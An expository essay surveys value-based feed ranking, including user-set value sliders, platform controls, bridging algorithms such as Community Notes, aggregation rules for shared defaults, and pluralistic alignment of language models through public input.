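A feed can follow a user's weights exactly without her noticing a difference, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell. In March 2025, 141 X users answered a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers then reranked up to about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed by each of that person's four highest-ranked values, one at a time. They showed the reranked top 20 next to the top 20 in X's order, without saying which was which.

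Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed at random, people saw the difference in about 52% of trials.

Some values were much easier to recognise in a feed than others. People recognised 89.7% of the feeds that favoured caring and 82.4% of those that favoured tradition, but only 62% of those that favoured independent action. They recognised 47.1% of those that favoured not upsetting others, which is no better than chance, though there were only 17 trials. That value is the closest of the 19 to the Islamic ban on backbiting, so a Muslim who wants to keep gossip out of her feed might be relying on the least dependable slider.

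In July 2025, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Everyone saw all 19, but the researchers randomly assigned each person either a limit of one to five sliders to change or no limit. Participants then tried to pick out their own feed from each of four new pairs. Those who had changed one slider succeeded in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more. After the same correction for guessing, the two groups saw the difference in about 45% and 23% of trials, respectively.

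After that initial drop, recognition didn't fall significantly further. The researchers hadn't planned to compare one slider with several, and their planned test for a steady decline found nothing significant, so the experiment should be repeated. Participants with more sliders didn't report significantly more effort. Some with a low limit were frustrated at having to leave out values they cared about, while some with no limit found 19 choices overwhelming.

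A feed might serve a user well without her noticing, because posts that balance five values don't stand out as being about any one of them. But if she can't see what her sliders do, she also can't tell if the company stops applying them.

To measure how much the sliders changed, the researchers compared X's own order with 188 reranked feeds from the 47 people who could use every slider. They used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that are in the same order in both feeds minus the share that are in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, which means that about 53% of pairs were in the same order and 47% were reversed.

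The near-zero tau shows that the sliders reordered the feed thoroughly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see, but the tau can't establish that by itself, since shuffling the posts at random would produce a similar result. The slider settings are better evidence of what people wanted, as they correlated moderately (0.39) with the values people had reported in the survey. The reranked feeds also gained much more content about other people's welfare than about power, wealth and success.

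Holding a value is still different from wanting to read about it, so a company that treats users' slider settings as a record of their beliefs can be mistaken. When thirteen other people talked through their choices, one said she cared about protecting nature but had turned that slider down because people on X would amplify the worst of any discussion. Another turned up the achievement slider to get posts about AI.

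### A library of 78 values

Sliders based on Schwartz's list don't cover humour, accuracy or spam, which many people care about in a feed. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines six lists instead. Three come from psychology, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The other three cover recommenders, communities on Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo. Stray and colleagues compiled the recommender list with the Partnership on AI.

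Together the lists held 145 values. The researchers removed those that a model can't find in a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually appeared together, which left 78. Their browser extension reorders an X feed in five to ten seconds, using the same kind of sum with labels of 0, 1 or 2.

Ten of the twelve interviewees preferred the whole library to a single list. In an experiment with 257 Americans, 44 got the library and the rest got one of the six lists. The average weight for "equality" was 0.50 among people with a short list that included it, and 0.07 among people with the library. Library users may have found a value closer to what they meant, such as tolerance or compassion.

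People with the library most often turned down spam and collectivism (43.2% each), followed by adherence to norms (40.9%). A user in Seoul or Durban who grew up with Confucian or Ubuntu ideas might well turn up collectivism and adherence to norms. If a company averaged these Americans' slider settings to make a worldwide default, it would apply their dislike of both values to users everywhere.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that the library, unlike Schwartz's circle, doesn't show which values conflict. But their own sliders also let users turn up conflicting values together, such as tradition and novelty, which can produce a feed that satisfies neither very well.

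Someone also has to manage a larger library of values. Kolluri and colleagues suggest a "marketplace of values" where communities add their own, which is close to letting a mosque publish an option. They leave open whether a committee should approve new values, and who should decide when two values are the same. In their own work, they merged any two values whose labels had a correlation of at least 0.6 across a sample of posts. If posts about humility usually also praised obedience, this rule would combine the two, although a monk who criticises his government needs them to be separate.

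### What platforms let people change

Commercial platforms now offer more control than they did a year ago, but mainly over topics rather than values. Since 2022, Facebook users have had buttons to see more or less of a kind of post, originally labelled "Show more" and "Show less" (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022). On 13 October 2026, Facebook added a chatbot to its Your Algorithm tool. Users can edit the list of interests the software has inferred, or describe what they want in their own words. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026).

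Instagram had the tool first, launching Your Algorithm for its short videos in December 2025 and extending it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026 (Сизов, 2026, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*). Users can also hide recommendations that contain particular words, or pause all recommendations. If they press "Not interested" on a post, Instagram stops showing them that author's posts and tries to demote similar ones, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*.

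TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters, but the company says the topic settings don't remove a subject entirely. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) also describes a feature of Meta's Threads that lets people address the algorithm in a public post. Because the post is public, it would be a poor way for a convert to ask for religious lessons.

Bluesky users can choose among custom feeds, each with its own ranking, or build their own with tools such as Graze. A mosque or a school could therefore offer a value-ranked feed without waiting for Bluesky to build one. On X, Alexandria works only in a web browser, because the big platforms generally don't let outsiders modify their phone apps.

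Written requests could eventually express values better than topics or sliders. Ruth might ask for caring in political posts but not mind sharp humour elsewhere, which no single weight for caring can express. A model would still have to interpret "caring", so she would need to see its interpretation and be able to correct it.

### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of a woman who spends two weeks reading everything she can find about a serious illness while her friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but her feed may keep showing her content about the illness. She tells the app to stop, then watches one more video about it a few days later, so her behaviour now conflicts with her instruction.

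On Facebook, Meta combines the instructions people write with the signals it already had. A topic a user adds gets extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*.

A request could fade under such a system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a man asks for poetry. The software predicts an engagement score of 0.1 for a poem and 0.3 for a disaster video, and his request adds 0.3 to the poem's score. The poem now scores 0.4 and ranks first. When the extra weight runs out, the poem falls back to 0.1 unless he has responded to enough poems to raise the prediction. If he enjoyed every poem but pressed nothing, the disaster video returns to the top, even though he never withdrew his request.

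Some users already find that their instructions wear off. One person Kolluri and colleagues interviewed said that after they pressed "Not interested", a single wrong turn led back to the same subject. European officials made a similar complaint about TikTok. A full reset on Instagram doesn't solve the problem, because the app immediately starts learning from behaviour again.

When a user's clicks conflict with her settings, the software can ask whether she has changed her mind instead of inferring it from the clicks. There is some case for following the clicks, because people change their minds without updating their settings. A woman who removed politics in a quiet year may want it back during an election. But a click during a frightening week is weak evidence that she does, particularly if she removed the subject because she couldn't resist it.

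Trattner proposes that when a user removes a topic or pauses it for a month, the instruction should hold until the user changes it or the month ends. A request to see less of something can stay flexible, as long as the app explains this. Users should still be able to search for a paused topic and keep the accounts they follow. The app should also tell them what will replace the topic, which could otherwise be whatever is most popular.

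This seems right for instructions about what to avoid. It is harder to apply to requests for more of something, because a feed can run out of good poems. European guidelines for protecting minors already recommend that feedback have lasting effects and that resets be permanent, but the guidelines are voluntary. A regulator could test compliance by removing a topic from trial accounts, playing one related video on each, and counting how often the topic came back over the next month.

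With value sliders, a user's behaviour can't change the weights, but it still affects which posts are available to rank. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reranked only posts that X had already chosen for each person, so someone who clicked on insults for years and then turned up the tolerance slider would get the most tolerant posts from a pool chosen partly for its insults. A platform could apply the weights earlier, when it first gathers candidate posts.

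### Expressing a value and serving it

The labels describe which values a post supports, not how it affects readers. A furious post defending tradition may score 6 for tradition and also lead readers to despise their neighbours. A harsh argument against Ruth's politics may score 0 for tolerance, even though she would practise tolerance by reading it patiently.

The scale also gives a post that contradicts a value the same 0 as a post unrelated to it. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and leaves the other sliders alone. A clip of a stranger's humiliation and a weather forecast both score 0. X's original order breaks the tie, so the clip comes first if X predicted it would get more replies. A scale from −6 to 6 would let the user demote cruelty directly, though the model's ability to label cruelty reliably would need testing.

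Adding up weighted labels also means that enough of one value can make up for any lack of another. Under Marco's weights, sufficiently exciting gossip can outrank news of any illness. A person who thinks backbiting is forbidden needs a separate rule that excludes it, because an exciting story could overcome even a large penalty in the formula.

Schwartz's scheme is a reasonable starting point because psychologists have tested it in many societies. Their results suggest that people in different cultures recognise these values and see similar conflicts among them, but not that each tradition would divide up morality as the list does. Awareness of God, for example, has no slider of its own. The nearest is tradition, which covers preserving "cultural, family, or religious traditions", but a Muslim may say she prays because God commands it, not to preserve a custom. A Buddhist who set pleasure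 to −1 would still have an endless feed, because the method changes the order of posts but not their number. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the method only in single sessions with people in the United States, so nobody knows how it would work in Jakarta or after a year.

Some traditions object to letting a person's present preferences decide the ranking at all. For Zhu Xi or a Buddhist teacher, a 20-year-old's slider settings reflect what an untrained person wants. Setting sliders does take more reflection than clicking, and a student could adopt her teacher's settings and keep them while her own judgement develops. This helps someone who has already decided to train, but gives no guidance to someone who sees no reason to.

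### When someone else sets the weights

Researchers paid participants to move the sliders, so the results don't show how many people would do so at home, and many probably wouldn't. Trattner warns that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

With every slider at 0, every post scores 0 and X's order breaks the ties, so the starting position looks neutral but leaves the engagement ranking unchanged. A company that wanted a different ranking for users who never move the sliders would have to choose the weights itself. It could also keep the sliders on the screen but add engagement to the formula as a twentieth term, with so much weight that the other 19 hardly mattered.

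Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a government could set the weights too. Suppose a law required every user's weight for tradition to be at least 1. Marco's religious lesson would move from last place to first, with a score of 8, and the opposing argument would drop from third to last. Officials would not have deleted any posts, and Marco could still find all five items by scrolling far enough. China already requires companies to display mainstream values in the most visible places, and labels like these would let its regulators specify how much of each value they wanted and check whether a company had complied.

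Platforms can make such interference easier to detect by showing users every weight that affects their feed, including those they didn't set. Software on the user's device could also recalculate the feed's order and compare it with the order shown. Companies should store slider settings as carefully as medical records, because people's values are linked to their politics. A file of everyone's weights for tradition, obedience and independent thought would help a government find believers and dissidents. Running the labelling model on the user's device, as Kolluri and colleagues suggest for privacy, would help keep the posts and weights out of such a file.

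## Setting one ranking for people who disagree

Even if every user adjusted their own settings, a company would still have to make some choices for everyone. A broadcaster has one front page, a new user sees a default feed, and an assistant usually gives one answer to a question. Some limits can't be switched off, so they apply even to people who object to them.

### Three ways to add up scores

Suppose students, journalists and members of a mosque share an app, and each group scores three possible default feeds from 0 to 10. The Open feed includes gossip and never ends. The Strict feed has no gossip and stops after 30 items. The Mixed feed shows a little gossip and suggests a break after 30 items. In this example, which uses made-up scores, all three groups give the current feed a 2. A group's gain from a new feed is its score for that feed minus 2.

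| Default | Students | Journalists | Mosque members | Average | Lowest score | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 9 | 3 | 7.3 | 3 | 8 × 7 × 1 = 56 |
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.0 | 5 | 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 |
| Mixed | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 | 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 |

Open has the highest average score, Strict has the highest minimum score, and Mixed has the largest product of gains, the criterion that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950.

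Averaging treats a point as worth the same to everyone. Moving from Mixed to Open raises the students' score by two points and the journalists' by one, and lowers the mosque members' by one. If the students' points stand for a small pleasure and the mosque members' point stands for a wrong against the person gossiped about, the sum combines things that aren't measured on the same scale. Averaging also gives more influence to people who exaggerate. If the mosque members gave Strict a 10 and the other feeds 0, Strict would have the highest average.

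Choosing the ranking whose lowest score is highest requires the levels of people's scores to be comparable, though a point doesn't have to be worth the same to everyone. The company has to believe that a student who says 5 is worse served than a mosque member who says 8, although the student may just score harshly. A group that dislikes nearly everything can also end up deciding the ranking for everyone else.

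Ranking feeds by the product of gains doesn't require comparing one group's gains with another's. If the journalists' gains were all twice as large, every product would double and the order would stay the same. The ranking does depend on what happens if nobody agrees, which here means keeping the present feed. If the mosque members rated that feed 0 instead of 2, the products would be 168 for Open, 72 for Strict and 144 for Mixed. Open would rank first, so the mosque members would get the feed they like least because they were worse off to begin with. A company using this method would be putting a group at a disadvantage because it had already served them badly.

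The table counts the three groups equally. If the company counts people instead, and mosque members make up 80% of users and the other two groups 10% each, Strict has the highest average, 7.4. If students make up 80%, Open has the highest average, 9.2. Counting groups equally protects small ones, but someone has to decide what counts as a group. If the mosque split into two congregations with the same views, Strict's average would rise above Open's. Splitting a group makes no difference if the company compares worst scores instead of averages, but then a group of a dozen people can outweigh a million.

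All these rules also treat each group as if it had one opinion. If a 15-year-old wants to hear from a scholar her parents distrust, her preference doesn't show in the mosque's score.

### Posts that opponents both like

Bridging means ranking content higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Ovadya and Thorburn set out the main proposal in *Bridging Systems* (2023). They want platforms to increase understanding and trust across divides, so that conflict becomes more productive without disappearing. They don't recommend simply showing people more posts from the other side, which can make relations worse.

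The best-known working example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. From past ratings, software places each rater and each note on a line, with people who tend to rate alike close together. In simplified form, it then fits this formula, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful":

predicted rating = 0.5 + note's helpfulness + note's position × rater's position

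Suppose one camp of raters has position 1 and the other has position −1. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the note gets a position of 0.5, which fully explains the ratings, and a helpfulness of 0. If both camps rate it 1, it gets a position of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.5. The basic rule publishes notes with a helpfulness of at least 0.40, so it publishes only the note that both camps liked. Until the end of February 2022, a note needed 84% of its raters to find it helpful, so a camp that supplied 90% of the raters could have published the one-sided note by itself.

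*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the change. Raters became less clearly divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators rated the later notes higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Other things also changed at X during those months, so the comparison can't prove that bridging caused the shift.

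In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feed rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing didn't measurably change.

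The ranking closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's proposal replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. Its effect on polarisation was too small to distinguish from chance, and people spent less time on X. Two other rankings did reduce polarisation measurably. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts while demoting insults and outrage, and the other added stories from 95 credible news sources of different leanings. Neither required approval from both parties. The trial therefore supports changing feeds to reduce polarisation more than it supports bridging itself, although it tested bridging with a model's guesses about what each party values, which are a weak substitute for asking people.

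### From political camps to cultures

Bridging adapts to local politics because the software learns the divide from the ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that the software captured the main political divide in all 13 countries studied. That divide varies by country. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023), which studied Twitter networks in nine countries, found that German users split mainly between supporters of the establishment and populists, rather than between left and right.

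The bridging rule is least useful where people disagree most. During the 2024 American election, X published 6.9% of the proposed notes about the election and 14.7% of all proposed notes. It published 39% of those about scams and impersonation. A front page ranked only by bridging would probably have many warnings about scams and little about the election.

People can also be split by more than one divide. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes on which left and right barely differed, X had published 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. Still, a system that measures only one divide can't distinguish a note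 that few people like from one that left and right both accept and only people who distrust institutions reject.

Moral traditions differ in many ways. A Confucian and a Muslim may agree about gossip but disagree about which teachers to trust, while two Muslims may disagree about whether to have a feed at all. The software also needs people to rate the same items, and readers in Jakarta and Durban seldom see the same ones. Even within Community Notes, Greek notes received a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X published a smaller share of them. The difference in publication disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings. Approval across parties in one country is therefore poor evidence of approval across cultures.

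A post can win genuine approval from opposing groups and still be a poor choice to promote. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and by the same logic a post mocking atheists could appeal to both Christians and Muslims. Puppy videos also appeal to people on both sides, but don't help them understand each other. In the dispute over the tram line, a post that pleases both supporters and people worried about the cost may leave out the tenants who would lose their homes.

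The result also depends on who rates. A small minority casts a disproportionate share of the ratings on Community Notes, and *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that they are substantially more polarised than other raters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that 5% to 20% of raters acting strategically can suppress helpful notes of their choice.

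Bridging seems most useful as one factor in ranking political posts, alongside guaranteed space for people both camps overlook. It makes little sense for religious lessons, because an atheist's approval is no reason to show a Muslim a particular talk on prayer.

### Works that everybody should meet

Public broadcasters have long tried to give a whole country some experiences in common, including programmes by and about its minorities. Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, turned that aim into a metric. Editors choose categories of work that recommenders tend to neglect, and the metric estimates the probability that every user has become familiar with each category:

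commonality = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Each p is one user's chance of becoming familiar with the category, which depends on how many of the category's works appear before that user is likely to stop browsing. Commonality is 0.09 if one user has a 90% chance and another has 10%, but 0.25 if both have 50%, even though the average chance is the same. Like the product of gains, this formula penalises a system heavily for leaving someone out. The product becomes tiny with many users (about 0.00004 for 1,000 people with a 99% chance each), so it is useful only for comparing systems.

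Ferraro and colleagues tried the metric on about twenty film recommenders. The recommenders that better predicted what each person would like tended to score worse on commonality, so a company that wants both will have to compromise between them. The metric also assumes that people become familiar with what appears on their screens, so someone who scrolls past ten Senegalese films counts as knowing something about them.

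The choice of categories matters more than the formula. The categories in the test included films by women, independent films, films with gay or transgender themes, and films from regions such as West Africa and South Asia. Which films count as "neglected" depends on where the viewer is, since Nigerian films are rare in Denmark but common in Lagos. Some religious communities would object to some of these categories, though some of their children would welcome them. A government could also use the metric to check that its slogans had reached everyone.

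In a longer paper, *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) say that the editors should be accountable to a wider community. Commonality fits a city or a country better than the whole world, because a worldwide app has no equivalent of a national broadcaster's charter, regulator and public that pays for it. Before the vote on the tram line, for instance, a city's news service could aim for every resident to see the tenants' case at least once, whether or not they click on it.

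### Negotiation between model cultures

In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues had language models negotiate on behalf of countries. They turned answers to the World Values Survey into about 150,000 written questions and answers, and used these to train one model each for Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. The models then negotiated in pairs over contested questions from a set of 457.

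Each model begins with a few guidelines that state its country's core position. The software scores each guideline on how close it stays to that position, how close it comes to the other side's guidelines, and whether it adds anything new, in the proportions 5:5:2. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a weighting of both sides' guidelines in which neither model could raise its score by changing only its own weights. Each model then proposes another guideline, and the process repeats until no proposal improves the proposer's score.

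On the team's measure of acceptance, the method scored 84%, compared with about 40% for two simpler methods. The models also kept slightly more of their original values (56% against 50%). In ordinary debate, the Thai and American models tended to end up near the American position, while the new method produced compromises closer to the middle.

These percentages are calculated from text and don't measure people's consent. "Acceptance" is based on how well each model predicts the other's text. The published formula divides the gap after negotiation by the gap before it, so a high score would seem to mean that little had changed. The reported figure is presumably the share of the gap that closed. The closeness of two guidelines is also based on how similar their texts are, so "gossip is permitted" may count as close to "gossip is forbidden" because the sentences share most of their words.

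Better measures wouldn't make the models representatives. The survey never asked Iraqis about feeds, using one model per country leaves out Iraqis who disagree with its position, and no Iraqi appointed the model or can dismiss it. The model also isn't affected by the concessions it makes. Zhang and colleagues take their idea of consensus from Rawls, but an equilibrium is closer to the truce he contrasted with consensus, because it shows only that neither side can gain by changing its position alone. Such negotiations could still be a cheap way to draft compromises, which people could then accept, rewrite or reject.

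### Giving people a part in the design

In most companies, designers think of a change, test it on old data and try it on users, who take part mainly by clicking. *Recommending With, Not For* contrasts this with co-design, which grew out of Scandinavian trade unions' efforts to give workers a say in the computers they would have to use. Co-designers help decide what the system is for and what counts as success. They can include people who never open the app, such as the residents of a neighbourhood that appears in its crime stories.

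Those residents might point out problems that click data would not reveal, such as the app showing every arrest but no acquittals. But a workshop holds perhaps twenty people, and those with free evenings and confidence in meetings are more likely to come. The company also keeps the final decision unless it agrees in advance to follow the workshop's conclusions. Co-design is therefore better for finding harms and framing options than for producing a mandate for a worldwide default.

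Communities can make more of the decisions themselves if software reduces the work involved. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) presents a system in which a community names its curators, and a model uses other members' votes to predict whether each curator would approve a new post. The post appears in the main feed if enough curators have approved it or probably would. On Reddit data, the model predicted curators' votes correctly 82% of the time, compared with 66% for the ordinary majority score. In one large community, this kind of curation roughly halved the number of antisocial posts.

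A community could appoint as curators three editors, a round table with seats for minorities, or all its members, including people who read but rarely vote. The choice changes the feed enough that people in tests could tell which group had curated a version. Power therefore lies with whoever appoints the curators and sets the share of them who must approve a post. On a round table of twelve with two seats for a minority, a threshold of half lets the other ten approve posts that both minority members reject, while requiring unanimity gives every member a veto. The software also mispredicts nearly one vote in five, so curators should regularly check what it has held back.

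### One question to an assistant, answered three ways

An assistant's answer has less room for variety than a front page. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. Suppose residents ask, "Should our city build the tram line?" As before, supporters make up 60% of the city, people worried about the cost 30%, and the tenants 10%.

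Under Overton pluralism, the assistant gives all the reasonable answers. Every resident gets the case for better transport, the objection to the cost and the tenants' complaint. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. Somebody has to decide where that range ends, and a view that is acceptable in one country may be outside it in another. The approach can also make a factual matter look like a difference of opinion. If the budget is public, the assistant should state it rather than offer several perspectives on it.

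With steerable pluralism, the assistant answers from a perspective chosen by the user or the operator. A resident could ask how the tenants' association sees the plan and get the association's strongest argument. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts both personalisation and adapting a model to a culture in this category. This approach suits someone who wants to understand a position, but an assistant that always answers from the user's own perspective reflects their views back to them, as Leo XIV fears.

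Distributional pluralism means that the model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If a thousand residents ask, about 600 hear that the city should build the line, 300 hear that it costs too much, and 100 hear about the tenants who would be evicted. This is useful for simulating a survey. It works less well as advice, because each resident gets one view, chosen by chance, without learning that the others exist, and nine in ten never hear about the evictions.

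Developers also have to specify whose judgements they are trying to match, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, whether those of everyone, a country or region, or a smaller group. The proportions might be reversed in the tenants' own district. A sensible default for a question like this one would be to state the facts, set out the main positions, indicate who holds them, and take one side's perspective only on request. Developers may not need a separate model for each community to do this, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to present several views.

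### Asking the public about defaults

AI companies have begun to ask the public how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered people's views on Polis and trained a model to follow the resulting principles. Polis participants write statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike, so organisers can see which statements have support in every group.

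OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these disagreements suggested and set others aside.

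OpenAI's survey was better than asking only staff, but the company kept most of the power. It chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt, and it didn't check the final proposals with participants. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English, which excludes most people in many of the places an assistant serves. Public opinion may also change too quickly for a single survey to justify a default for long. Several teams in OpenAI's earlier grant programme found that views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

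OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public input. The 2025 exercise focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. That research might lead to several defaults reflecting different values, but the company would still need a rule for deciding which default to give users who don't choose.
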